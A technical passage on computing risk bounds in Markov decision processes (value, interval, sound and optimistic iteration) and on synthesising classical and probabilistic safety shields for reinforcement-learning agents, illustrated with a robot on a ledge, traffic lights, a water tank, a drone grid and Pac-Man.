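The search takes polynomial time in the size of the product and depends only on which moves are possible. The model checker uses their probabilities only in the final step, when it computes how likely the robot is to reach A.

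### How large the automaton can get

The robot's automaton has four states, but some short formulas need far larger automata. One example is the requirement that a crash never comes exactly n readings after a warning. A nondeterministic automaton can detect a violation with about n states, by guessing which warning will be followed by the crash and counting from there. A deterministic automaton has to record whether each of the last n readings contained a warning, which takes at least 2ⁿ states, or more than a million for n = 20.

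Any formula of length n has a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with at most 2^O(n) states. Making this automaton deterministic can add another exponential, so the deterministic Rabin automaton can be doubly exponential in n. For a long time the standard method was a complicated construction that Shmuel Safra published in 1988. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) avoids it by splitting the formula into parts with simple automata and combining those automata. The translation into Rabin automata is still doubly exponential, which is optimal in the worst case.

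Restricting the formula to safety properties does not remove the problem, because the naive bad-prefix automaton is also doubly exponential, according to *Model checking of safety properties* (2001). For systems without probabilities, the paper avoids this blowup by reusing the automaton for general properties and searching it for bad prefixes. This method doesn't carry over directly to MDPs, where a nondeterministic automaton can give the wrong probability.

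### The cost of checking LTL

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, determined how hard it is to check whether a formula holds with probability one. The best earlier general algorithm took time triply exponential in the length of the formula, for both Markov chains and MDPs.

| Task | Markov chain | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formula hold with probability one (in an MDP, under every policy)? | linear in the model, exponential in the formula | quadratic in the model, doubly exponential in the formula |
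| What is the probability (in an MDP, the maximal one)? | polynomial in the model, exponential in the formula | polynomial in the model, doubly exponential in the formula |

For Markov chains, they avoid deterministic automata. Their algorithm removes the temporal operators one at a time, from the inside out, by splitting states according to what will happen later. For example, if the robot always moves carefully, its crash probability from the ledge is 0.02. For the formula F crash, the algorithm therefore splits the ledge into one copy for runs that will crash and another for runs that won't. In the first copy, the probability of crashing on the next step is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, and otherwise the robot stays in the same copy. A new label on the copies then replaces F crash in the formula.

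Each removal at most doubles the size of the chain, so the time is exponential only in the size of the formula. Deciding whether a formula holds with probability one is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be done in polynomial space and is as hard as any problem that can. Checking LTL formulas on systems without probabilities has the same complexity.

The splitting relies on knowing the probability of each future, and in an MDP that probability depends on choices the policy has yet to make. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis therefore use automata that are only "almost" deterministic for MDPs. They also prove that the problem is complete for double exponential time, so the doubly exponential running time is unavoidable. This lower bound does not depend on any unproved assumption.

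The proof turns a long computation into a game. The policy writes out the successive contents of a memory with 2ⁿ cells, and a formula of length proportional to n checks that it follows the rules. The formula is too short to compare all the cells, so it checks one chosen at random. A policy that cheats on a single cell is caught with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ. Although this probability is tiny, the formula also requires the policy to win the game infinitely often, so a policy that has to cheat to win must cheat infinitely often and will almost surely be caught.

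These bounds apply to the worst-case formulas. *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications* identifies fragments of LTL that have smaller deterministic automata and are easier to check. Forejt and colleagues add that in practice the automaton is much smaller than the model. The number of states in the product is at most the number in the MDP times the number in the automaton, so a four-state automaton turns a model with a million states into one with at most four million.

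## Computing the probabilities and bounding their error

Once the model checker has marked the states to avoid, it computes the minimal and maximal risk of every state. It can ignore policies with memory because, as Forejt and colleagues point out, there is always a memoryless policy that attains the minimum by picking one definite action in each state, and another that attains the maximum. The robot on the ledge has four policies of this kind. From the entrance, they crash with probability 0.0396 (careful in both places), 0.118 (careful in either place and fast in the other) and 0.19 (fast in both). The minimal risk at the entrance is therefore 0.0396 and the maximal risk is 0.19. Larger models have too many policies to list. A model with two actions in each of 100 states has more than 10³⁰.

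### Equations for the two risks

The risk of a state depends on the risks of its successors. Let m(s) be the minimal risk of state s. If s is bad, m(s) = 1. Otherwise

m(s) = min over actions a of Σₜ P(s, a, t) × m(t).

The maximal risk M(s) satisfies the same equation with "max" in place of "min". With m(crash) = 1 and m(goal) = 0, the equations for the robot are

m(ledge) = min(0.01 + 0.50 × m(ledge), 0.10)

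m(entrance) = min(0.02 + 0.98 × m(ledge), 0.10 + 0.90 × m(ledge)).

On the ledge, a careful step gives 0.02 and a fast step gives 0.10, so m(ledge) = 0.02. At the entrance, a careful step then gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396. Taking the maximum instead gives 0.10 on the ledge and 0.19 at the entrance.

The robot stays at the goal forever, so the equation there is m(goal) = m(goal), which any number satisfies. The true risks are the least solution of the equations, which has the smallest possible value in every state, so m(goal) = 0.

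### Finding the zeros and ones first

Before it does any arithmetic, the model checker searches the model for states whose risk is exactly 0 or 1. The search depends only on which transitions are possible.

To find the states with minimal risk 0, the checker starts with the set of bad states and repeatedly adds every state in which all actions can lead into the set. Each remaining state has an action that certainly keeps the robot outside the set, so a policy can avoid the bad states forever. To find the states with maximal risk 0, the checker again starts with the bad states, but adds every state in which at least one action can lead into the set. In both cases, the goal is the only state of the robot's model that remains outside the set.

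A state has minimal risk 1 exactly when no policy can reach a state with minimal risk 0 from it. Katoen describes a search for the states with maximal risk 1. The search deletes every action that might lead to a state from which the bad states are unreachable, deletes every state that has no actions left, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In the robot's model, only the crash state has risk 1.

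These values are exact and leave fewer equations to solve. Fixing the zeros also gives the equations for the minimal risk a unique solution, though the equations for the maximal risk can still have several.

### Linear programming and policy iteration

Linear programming maximises or minimises a sum subject to linear constraints. For the minimal risk, the model checker maximises the sum of all m(s), with one constraint for each action:

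m(s) ≤ Σₜ P(s, a, t) × m(t).

The constraint for "careful" on the ledge is m(ledge) ≤ 0.01 + 0.50 × m(ledge), which simplifies to m(ledge) ≤ 0.02. The constraint for "careful" at the entrance then gives m(entrance) ≤ 0.0396. Maximising the sum raises both values to these limits. To compute the maximal risk, the checker minimises the sum and reverses the inequalities.

Linear programming can give exact answers in polynomial time, but *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) reports that the algorithms that guarantee polynomial time are impractical for most MDPs. Forejt and colleagues left linear programming out of their timing experiments because it could not handle models as large as theirs.

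Policy iteration starts with any memoryless policy, computes its risks, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. Suppose the robot starts with "fast in both places", which has a risk of 0.10 on the ledge and 0.19 at the entrance. One careful step before returning to this policy would lower the risk to 0.06 on the ledge and 0.118 at the entrance, so the algorithm switches to "careful" in both places. The new policy has risks of 0.02 and 0.0396, and no further switch lowers them. The algorithm always stops, because there are finitely many policies and each new one is better than the last. However, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* mentions that a version that changes one state at a time can need exponentially many rounds.

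### Value iteration

Most model-checking tools use value iteration because it is fast and scales well, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021). It starts with 1 for the bad states and 0 for all others. In each update, it inserts the current values into the right-hand sides of the equations to get new ones. For the minimal risk on the ledge, the first four updates give

0.01, 0.015, 0.0175, 0.01875.

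The value after k updates is exactly the minimal probability of a crash within k steps, so for a step-bounded requirement the model checker makes k updates and stops. A drone shield that looks 20 steps ahead needs 20 updates. For the maximal risk at the entrance, one update gives 0.10 and two give 0.19. The model checker compares these values with 0.15 to check P≤0.15[F≤1 crash] and P≤0.15[F≤2 crash].

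Without a step bound, the values rise towards the true risk. They never exceed those of any solution, so their limit, the true risk, is the least solution. This is because they start no larger than those of any solution, updating smaller values never gives larger results than updating larger ones, and updating a solution leaves it unchanged.

A common variant, Gauss-Seidel value iteration, uses each new value as soon as it is available. If it updates the ledge before the entrance, the first round already gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298 at the entrance, which the ordinary method reaches only in the second round. It also stores only one list of values. But k rounds no longer correspond to k steps, so this variant is unsuitable for step-bounded requirements.

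Forejt and colleagues timed three methods on models of network and consensus protocols. All three stopped when no value changed by more than 10⁻⁶.

| Model | States | Updates (value iteration) | Value iteration | Gauss-Seidel | Policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised consensus | 166,016 | 70,681 | 368.8 s | 190.1 s | 196.1 s |
| Shared network channel | 1,460,287 | 118 | 3.53 s | 2.44 s | 5.68 s |
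| Address assignment with a deadline | 666,378 | 122 | 1.09 s | 0.76 s | 6.86 s |

The number of states is a poor predictor of running time. The consensus model is the smallest of the three, but it took by far the longest because its values converged slowly.

### When the values seem to have settled

Tools usually stop value iteration when an update changes the values by less than a threshold, often 10⁻⁶, but the values can still be far from correct. If each careful step on the ledge were 25,000 times shorter, it would end in a crash with probability 0.0000004 and at the goal with probability 0.0000196. The robot would need many more steps, but its minimal risk on the ledge would still be 0.02. The second update would change no value by more than 10⁻⁶, so the tool would stop and return about 0.02 for the entrance, roughly half the true 0.0396. A test of the relative change would run much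 longer but would still stop too early, with a value of about 0.019 on the ledge instead of 0.02.

Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, give an example in which the error is far larger. A walker starts in the middle of a row of 21 places. The first coin toss picks a direction, and each later toss takes the walker one place further or back to the middle. By symmetry, the walker reaches each end first with probability 0.5. With a threshold of 0.001 on the absolute change, the model checker PRISM returned 0.000977 for one end, which is 1/2¹⁰, the probability of getting there in the first ten steps. With a relative threshold it returned 0.198. In both cases it reported that the iteration had converged. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* reports a similar error on a 41-state model, for which the correct answer was again 0.5 but PRISM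 returned about 0.1943 and another tool, MRMC, returned 0.

Lowering the threshold can reduce the error, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate result. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and a third model checker, Storm, on a small MDP whose maximal probability is 0.75. Both returned 0.7248 with a threshold of 10⁻⁶. With 10⁻⁸, the result was 0.7497.

Ordinary value iteration approaches the risk from below, so it can make a system look safer than it is. After three updates, the value at the entrance is 0.0347, so some policy would seem to meet a risk limit of 0.035, although every policy has a risk of at least 0.0396. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require an upper bound on the minimal risk before they build a shield. An underestimate is harmless for a requirement such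 as P≥0.85[F goal], because the true probability of success can only be higher.

### Iterating from above as well

Haddad and Monmege's interval iteration runs value iteration twice in parallel. One run starts from below as before. The other starts with 1 everywhere except in the states that are certainly safe. The true risk always lies between the two values.

| Updates | Minimal risk on the ledge | Minimal risk at the entrance |
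|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.02 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.015 to 0.06 | 0.0298 to 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.0175 to 0.04 | 0.0347 to 0.0788 |
| 4 | 0.01875 to 0.03 | 0.03715 to 0.0592 |

After k updates, the upper value is the minimal probability that the robot does not reach the goal within k steps, so every unfinished crossing counts as a crash. The 0.0788 in the table is also the minimal risk in the earlier example where a third reading on the ledge was a violation, because there too the robot had three steps to get from the entrance to the goal.

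The algorithm stops when the gap is below the chosen threshold in every state. For the robot and a threshold of 10⁻⁶, this takes 19 updates. For the walker and a threshold of 0.001, Haddad and Monmege's program took 10,548 updates and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

They also prove a limit on the number of updates. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability. Suppose that, whatever the policy, a run from any state has a chance of at least η^I of finishing within I steps. After n × I updates, the gap is then at most

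(1 − η^I)ⁿ.

The robot can finish in one step from either place, so I = 1, and η = 0.01. For a gap of 10⁻⁶, the formula gives an upper limit of 1,375 updates, but the algorithm needs only 19. If all probabilities in the model are fractions, the algorithm can find the exact risk by continuing until the interval contains only one fraction that could be the answer. The proven limit on the number of updates this takes grows exponentially with the number of states.

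### An idle robot

Interval iteration can fail to close the gap if the equations have more than one solution. Suppose the robot on the ledge has a third action, "idle", which leaves it on the ledge with probability 1. Its minimal risk there is now 0, because it can idle forever. The equation becomes

m(ledge) = min(0.01 + 0.50 × m(ledge), 0.10, m(ledge)),

and every number from 0 to 0.02 satisfies it. From below, the value stays at the correct 0. From above, it falls through 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03 towards 0.02, and no number of updates takes it lower. A policy that idles for one step and then moves carefully still has a risk of 0.02. Only idling forever removes the risk, and iteration from above never gives credit for an infinite wait.

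Linear programming would also return 0.02, because it finds the largest values that satisfy the constraints. Policy iteration could stop there too, since switching from "careful" to "idle" for one step does not improve the value.

The search for zeros solves the problem for minimal risks. The ledge now has an action that cannot lead to a crash, so the search fixes the ledge's minimal risk at 0. The minimal risk at the entrance is then 0.02, the probability of a crash on a careful first step.

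For maximal risks this search is not enough. The equation on the ledge is now

M(ledge) = max(0.01 + 0.50 × M(ledge), 0.10, M(ledge)),

and every number from 0.10 to 1 satisfies it. Iteration from above starts at 1 and stays there, because idling preserves any value. The true maximal risk is 0.10, so a search for zeros and ones does not find it.

The ledge with "idle" is an end component, a part of the model where the robot can stay forever. Haddad and Monmege collapse each end component that the robot can leave into a single state and keep only the actions that can lead out. This removes "idle", and iteration from above then gives 0.51, 0.265, 0.1425 and then exactly 0.10. In an end component with several states, the robot can move from any state to any other before it leaves, so all its states have the same maximal risk and merging them does not change that risk. End components that the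 robot cannot leave and that contain no bad state become a single state with risk 0.

Haddad and Monmege point out that, contrary to a theorem in Baier and Katoen's textbook, fixing the states with maximal probability 0 does not make the solution for maximal probabilities unique.

"Idle" can also lead the model checker to derive a wrong policy from correct values. On the ledge, "fast" and "idle" both attain the maximal value of 0.10 in the equation, but a robot that always idles never crashes. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by recording the policy during value iteration and changing an action only when the new one gives a strictly higher value. Only "fast" raises the value, from 0 to 0.10.

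### Faster upper bounds

Interval iteration can be slow. It took roughly 300,000 updates in both PRISM and Storm on Quatmann and Katoen's MDP, where the answer is 0.75. Their method, sound value iteration, obtains its upper bounds from its lower bounds.

In a Markov chain, let x be the probability of reaching a bad state from s within k steps, and let y be the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. If u is the highest risk of any undecided state, the risk of s is at most x + y × u. For the state that has this highest risk, the inequality is u ≤ x + y × u, and therefore

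u ≤ x / (1 − y).

Since we do not know which state has the highest risk, we compute this ratio for every undecided state and take the largest as an upper bound. The smallest ratio is a lower bound on the risk of every undecided state.

Suppose the robot always moves carefully. After two steps from the entrance, x = 0.0298 and y = 0.49, so the ratio x/(1 − y) is about 0.058. After two steps from the ledge, x = 0.015 and y = 0.25, so the ratio is 0.02. The risk at the entrance is therefore at least 0.0298 + 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0396 and at most about 0.058, and the lower bound is already the exact value. After two updates on the same chain, interval iteration gives bounds of 0.0298 and 0.5198.

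In an MDP, the best action for the next k steps can depend on u. The algorithm therefore also records how low u can go before another action would become better, and does not lower its bound below that point. Without this limit, the upper bound in one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples would fall to 0.29, below the true maximal probability of 0.5. They prove that, once the end components have been collapsed, the method always stops with an error no larger than the user requested. On 130 test problems, it was on average about 20% faster than interval iteration.

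Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound on the true risks and then checks whether an update would increase the guessed value of any state. If it would not, the guess is called an inductive upper bound, and it is never below the true risks. This is because value iteration from below starts below the guess and no update can carry it past, so it converges to true risks that are no higher than the guess.

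*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) runs ordinary value iteration until it seems to have converged, then adds a small margin to the result and updates once more. On the ledge, three updates give 0.0175. With a margin of 0.001, the guess is 0.0185. An update raises it to 0.01925, so the guess is not confirmed as an upper bound. Two more updates from 0.0175 give 0.019375, and the new guess is 0.020375. An update lowers this to 0.0201875, which proves that the true risk lies between 0.019375 and 0.020375.

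If some values rise and others fall, the algorithm keeps updating until the check is conclusive or it discards the guess. The original version might never stop. A later version never increases the guessed values and limits the length of each check. It always stops, except possibly when computing maximal probabilities in models with uncollapsed end components.

Hartmanns and Kaminski compared the methods on 94 problems, half about probabilities and half about expected rewards. Wherever there was a reference result, interval, sound and optimistic value iteration were all correct, while ordinary value iteration was sometimes wrong. The optimistic method usually took less than 50% longer than the ordinary one, and where it took much longer, the ordinary method was often wrong. For probabilities, none of the three sound methods was clearly the fastest overall, because building and preparing the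 model took much of the time. When all three started from the same fully prepared model, the optimistic method was faster on all but six problems.

*Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) uses the optimistic method because it has done well in such comparisons. New variants continue to appear, including the one in *Value iteration with guessing for Markov chains and Markov decision processes* (2025). All of these bounds assume that the computer's arithmetic is accurate. Computing with exact fractions removes rounding errors, but Hartmanns and Kaminski note that it is too slow for larger models.

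A shield may need an inductive upper bound, as that of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does, so that every state has at least one action whose computed risk stays within the state's bound. For example, 0.04 at the entrance and 0.03 on the ledge are both correct upper bounds on the minimal risk, but together they are not inductive. A careful step from the entrance has a computed risk of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0494, and a fast step has a higher one, so a shield that allowed only actions within the bound of 0.04 would block both. The upper values of interval iteration are inductive after every update, because the first update cannot raise any of them above 1 and later updates preserve the order.

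### Comparing the risks with the limit

The owner's limit of 0.15 lies between the minimal risk of 0.0396 and the maximal risk of 0.19, so the agent could exceed the limit without a shield, and a shield can prevent this. If the limit were 0.20, the agent would need no shield. If it were 0.03, no shield could meet it, and the owner would have to change the robot, the ledge or the limit.

The model checker often has only bounds on the two risks. Each conclusion then needs a bound from a particular side.

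| Conclusion | What proves it |
|---|---|
| Every policy is acceptable | The upper bound on the maximal risk is at most λ |
| Some policy is unacceptable | The lower bound on the maximal risk is above λ |
| Some policy is acceptable | The upper bound on the minimal risk is at most λ |
| No policy is acceptable | The lower bound on the minimal risk is above λ |

Ordinary value iteration gives only lower bounds, so it can prove that a policy exceeds the limit but not that a policy stays within it. With both lower and upper bounds, the model checker can often stop early. After two updates, the upper bound on the minimal risk at the entrance is 0.118, which shows that some policy stays within a limit of 0.15. Showing the same for a limit of 0.05 would take five updates, after which the upper bound is 0.0494. If the limit were exactly 0.0396, it would always lie between the two bounds, and only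 an exact computation could decide whether some policy stays within it.

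## Shields that rule out every violation

With a risk limit of 0, a shield has to prevent every violation, however unlikely, as the earliest shields did.

### Correcting the outputs of a circuit

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) attach a shield to a circuit that is too complex to verify or whose maker keeps the source code secret. At every time step, the shield reads the circuit's inputs and outputs and can change the outputs before they take effect. It must do this immediately because it cannot halt the circuit or wait for the next input.

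The shield must meet two conditions. Correctness means that the circuit and the shield together always satisfy the critical requirements, whatever the circuit does. Minimal interference means that the shield changes an output only when it must, and as little as possible. Correctness alone would be easy, since a shield for traffic lights could keep every light red.

Traffic lights are in fact the main example of Bloem and colleagues. A highway crosses a farm road, and there are three requirements:

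- The two roads never have a green light at the same time.
- Both lights are red while an emergency vehicle approaches.
- The green light never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller now turns both lights green. The shield can correct this by leaving only the farm road green or by turning both lights red. Both outputs are legal, so there is no way to tell which one a correct controller would have produced, and the outputs that are legal next depend on which it was. The shield keeps track of both possibilities until a later output fits only one of them. It counts a new violation only if an output fits neither.

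A k-stabilising shield may deviate from the circuit's outputs for at most k consecutive steps, starting at the last moment when it can still prevent a violation. If the circuit makes another error during this period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the requirements but no longer limits its deviations.

Bloem and colleagues added a bug to a traffic light controller so that, in rare cases, it switched the green light directly from the farm road to the highway. Their 1-stabilising shield turned both lights red for one step and then allowed the highway's light to turn green. A 2-stabilising shield could also have left the farm road's light green for that step, but it would have had to deviate from the controller's output again in the next one.

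For some requirements, no k is large enough. Suppose a circuit must choose one of two modes at the start and keep to it forever, but its first output fits neither. The shield has to pick a mode, and if the circuit then follows the other one, the shield has to correct every later output because of that single error.

Tracking all the possibilities takes a lot of computation, since their number can grow exponentially with the size of the requirement's automaton. The tool built a shield for the traffic lights in a fraction of a second. For nine sets of requirements on a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection, the time ranged from 0.1 to 242 seconds, and three sets were still unsolved after an hour.

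### From a formula to a game

The requirements for the traffic lights concern only the controller's inputs and outputs. Whether a car's action is safe also depends on how the car moves, so the car's shield needs a model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build the shield from an LTL safety formula and an abstraction of the environment. The abstraction is an automaton that covers every sequence of actions and observations the real environment can produce. It may also cover sequences that never occur, which can make the shield stricter but not less safe.

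One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The abstraction divides the tank's infinitely many possible water levels into 100 bands of one litre each. The finished shield does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres can flow in during the three seconds before the agent can close it again.

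The product of the abstraction and the formula's automaton is a two-player safety game. It works like the product model for an MDP, but without probabilities. In each state s the agent picks an action a, and the environment then picks the next state from a set T(s, a) of possible successors. The agent wins if the game never enters a bad state.

If the real environment does something that the abstraction does not cover, Alshiekh and colleagues count this as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. From then on, the shield permits every action. Alechina and Logan call this choice debatable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, and it does remove the protection once the model has turned out to be wrong.

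The game's states must also contain any part of the past that the requirement depends on. For example, whether a car one metre from a wall is safe depends on its speed. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study limits on speed, acceleration and further derivatives of a position. If the highest derivative is the k-th, a shield that stores the last k positions is as permissive as one that stores more. A shield that stores only k − 1 may be unable to keep the system safe.

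### Finding the winning region

The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid the bad states forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm finds it by deletion:

1. Start with all states that are not bad.
2. Delete every state in which each action has a possible successor outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, permit the actions whose possible successors all remain.

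A simplified version of the delivery drone flies over a grid with columns 1 to 4 from west to east and rows A to D from south to north. A building fills cells 4A, 4B and 4C. The drone can fly one cell north or east, but the wind may carry it one cell northeast instead. Its flight ends safely when it reaches row D.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | end | end | end | end |
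| C | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| B | north, east | north | deleted first | building |
| A | north | deleted second | deleted first | building |

The first pass deletes 3A and 3B, because the wind can carry the drone from there into the building whichever way it tries to fly. The second pass deletes 2A, because both actions there can take the drone to 3B, although no single step from 2A can hit the building. The third pass deletes nothing. The shield then blocks "east" in 1A, 2B and 3C, and permits every other action in the remaining cells. In 1A it acts three steps before a possible crash.

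After deleting a state, a program can cross out the predecessors' actions that might lead to it, instead of searching the whole grid again. It then deletes any predecessor that has no actions left. It crosses out each action at most once, so the running time is linear in the size of the game. The game can be very large because it contains the formula's automaton.

### Why the probabilities do not matter

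The algorithm uses only the sets of possible successors. If the wind diverts the drone on 5% of its moves, the minimal risk is 0.05 in 3B and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 in 2A. If the wind diverts half of all moves, the minimal risk in 2A is 0.25, a hundred times higher. The algorithm deletes 2A in both cases.

For a safety property, a policy has risk 0 exactly when none of its possible runs violates the requirement. So when the risk limit is 0, it makes no difference whether chance or an opponent picks the next state. The winning region is the set of states whose minimal risk is 0, and the deletion algorithm is the one a model checker uses to find those states.

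A designer can therefore build such a shield even when there is too little data to estimate probabilities, or when another agent chooses the next state and its behaviour has no known distribution.

### Safe, and as permissive as possible

Safety follows by induction if the starting state is in the winning region. Every state in the region has at least one permitted action, because the algorithm deletes any state without one. Every possible successor of a permitted action is also in the region. The system therefore never leaves the region, which contains no bad state, and the shield always has an action to permit.

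To prove that the shield is maximally permissive, we have to show that no safe shield could permit any action it blocks. The environment can force a violation in one step from any state that the first pass deletes. From any state that the second pass deletes, it can force the system into a bad or already deleted state, which leads to a violation within two steps. The same argument covers all later passes. A blocked action has at least one possible successor that is bad or deleted, so if the agent takes that action, the environment can pick that successor and force a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards.

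The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is maximally permissive for the abstraction, but the real environment may allow fewer outcomes than the abstraction does. Their proof constructs an MDP that fits the abstraction and gives every successor the abstraction allows a positive probability. In this MDP, a violation would be possible after a blocked action, whatever policy followed. A less restrictive shield would therefore fail in at least one environment that the designer has not ruled out. If the real wind never blew in row A, flying east from 1A would be harmless, but the drone's shield would still block it.

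Classical shields can be combined safely, so there is a single most permissive one. If one shield permits "north" in a state and another permits "east", a shield that permits both is safe, since each action keeps the system in the winning region. Under a positive risk limit, however, combining two safe shields can produce an unsafe one, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out.

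### Before or after the agent's choice

The winning region can serve as a pre-shield, which lists the permitted actions for the agent, or as a post-shield, which replaces unsafe actions the agent chooses. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) passes the list to the agent as a mask, which marks each action as permitted or forbidden. If the agent's policy is random, the mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to 0 and scales up the others. For example, if a policy picks three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the third is forbidden, the probabilities of the first two become 0.625 and 0.375.

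The learning algorithm also has to apply the mask when it estimates future rewards. Q-learning, for example, estimates the total reward that follows each action in each state, and updates each estimate using the estimate for the best action in the next state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) restricts the choice of next action to the permitted ones. Otherwise, the estimate could include rewards that the agent can never collect.

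A post-shield works even if training is over and the policy is fixed, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The shield can replace every unsafe action with the same fixed safe action, but the agent then tries that safe action unusually often during training. Picking at random among the safe actions avoids this bias. In the version by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

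It is less obvious what the learning algorithm should record when the shield replaces an action. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four methods.

| Method | Action the algorithm updates | Reward it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | the chosen one | the reward received |
| Penalty | the chosen one | the reward received minus a penalty |
| Safe action | the one carried out | the reward received |
| Both | each of the two | with a penalty for the chosen one, without for the one carried out |

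If the shield replaces "fast" with "careful", the naive method's estimate for "fast" correctly predicts what happens when the agent chooses "fast" under this shield, although it is wrong about the ledge itself. The agent may then keep choosing "fast", which does no harm as long as the shield stays in place. A penalty discourages such choices, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that it does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, with or without a penalty.

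Like Könighofer and colleagues, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends updating the action that was carried out. This causes a problem for on-policy algorithms, which assume that their data come from the current policy, because a replacement action comes from the shield. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect the safe-action method to suit off-policy algorithms better, since these can learn from actions that another policy chose.

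Experiments on penalties have given conflicting results. Krasowski and colleagues tested five learning algorithms on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor, and found that a penalty improved training. But in one of the grids that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, the only agent to find the best path had no penalty and submitted a ranked list of three actions. Krasowski and colleagues also found that replacing actions worked better on average than masking them. This may not hold for a short list of actions, because their mask for continuous actions had to fit the safe actions into a simple box, which can exclude some of them.

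A learning algorithm can still converge when a shield is in place. The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges on this one. Alshiekh and colleagues also require that the agent be able to observe the shield's state and that the rule for replacing actions stay the same during training.

### The first experiments with learning agents

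Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five simulated tasks.

| Task | Learning algorithm | What the shield prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | Q-learning with a table | hitting walls, staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid | Q-learning with a table | hitting walls or a moving opponent |
| Car driving round a block | Q-learning with a neural network | hitting walls |
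| Submarine in the Atari game Seaquest | Q-learning with a neural network | running out of oxygen, surfacing too early without any divers |
| Hot-water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a related on-policy algorithm | overflowing, running dry, switching the valve too soon |

The shields for the grids, the car and the tank each took 2 seconds or less to build. In the grids, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. Violations earned negative rewards, which only unshielded robots received. In the 9 × 9 grid, the unshielded robot trained with a large penalty for violations never reached the highest reward, so the penalty did not replace the shield.

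The car moved 3 pixels per step in an area of 480 × 480 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees at a time. Its shield's only input was which side of the car was less than 60 pixels from a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

In Seaquest, the agent received only the images on the screen, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's score. In the water tank task, agents with and without a shield learned an optimal policy, but the shielded agents learned it much sooner.

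Safety may not be the only reason the agent learned faster in the grids. Whenever the shield rejected an action, the agent updated two to four of its estimates instead of one, so it learned more from that step. The abstractions of both grids were also exact, so these experiments did not test how well a shield works when its model is wrong.

In a newer simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivers packages while a second drone flies nearby. They model the second drone as an opponent trying to collide with the first, so the shield's guarantee holds however the second drone behaves. The shielded agent had no collisions in five training runs. The unshielded agent learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after far more training.

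### Why the ledge has no classical shield

At both the entrance and the ledge, "careful" and "fast" can each end in a crash, so the first pass of the algorithm deletes both states and leaves only the goal. The robot starts outside the winning region, so no classical shield exists for it. The algorithm would delete the same states even if a careful step ended in a crash only once in a billion times.

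If the robot could wait at the entrance, the entrance would remain in the winning region, but the shield would permit only waiting.

The designer could instead leave crashes during careful steps out of the model because they are rare. The algorithm would then keep the entrance and the ledge and permit only careful movement in both. In this model the robot never crashes, but the real robot would still crash with probability 0.0396. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same dilemma for sensors that occasionally fail. A model without the failures is too optimistic, and a shield that always assumes the worst is too restrictive to be useful. They recommend keeping the failures in the model with their probabilities and accepting a small risk.

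## Shields that compare each action with the safest one

A shield that allows some risk needs a rule for how much to allow. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020, preprint 2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues define a δ-shield, which compares each action with the safest action in the same state and blocks it if it is too many times riskier.

One test case is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch him. Könighofer (2019), in *Shield Synthesis for AI*, notes that a classical shield is not realisable for the original game, because it would have to work against every possible movement of the ghosts, including those that trap Pac-Man from all sides. But each ghost tends to move in its own way, and a δ-shield can make use of these tendencies.

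### Learning how the ghosts move

Jansen and colleagues represent the maze as a graph, with positions as nodes and possible moves as edges. They watch each ghost in small mazes and count its moves. To need fewer observations, they divide the maze into zones relative to the ghost, such as near or far and north or south. They assume the ghost reacts to the zone Pac-Man is in, not his exact position. This also lets them use the same model of the ghost in larger mazes.

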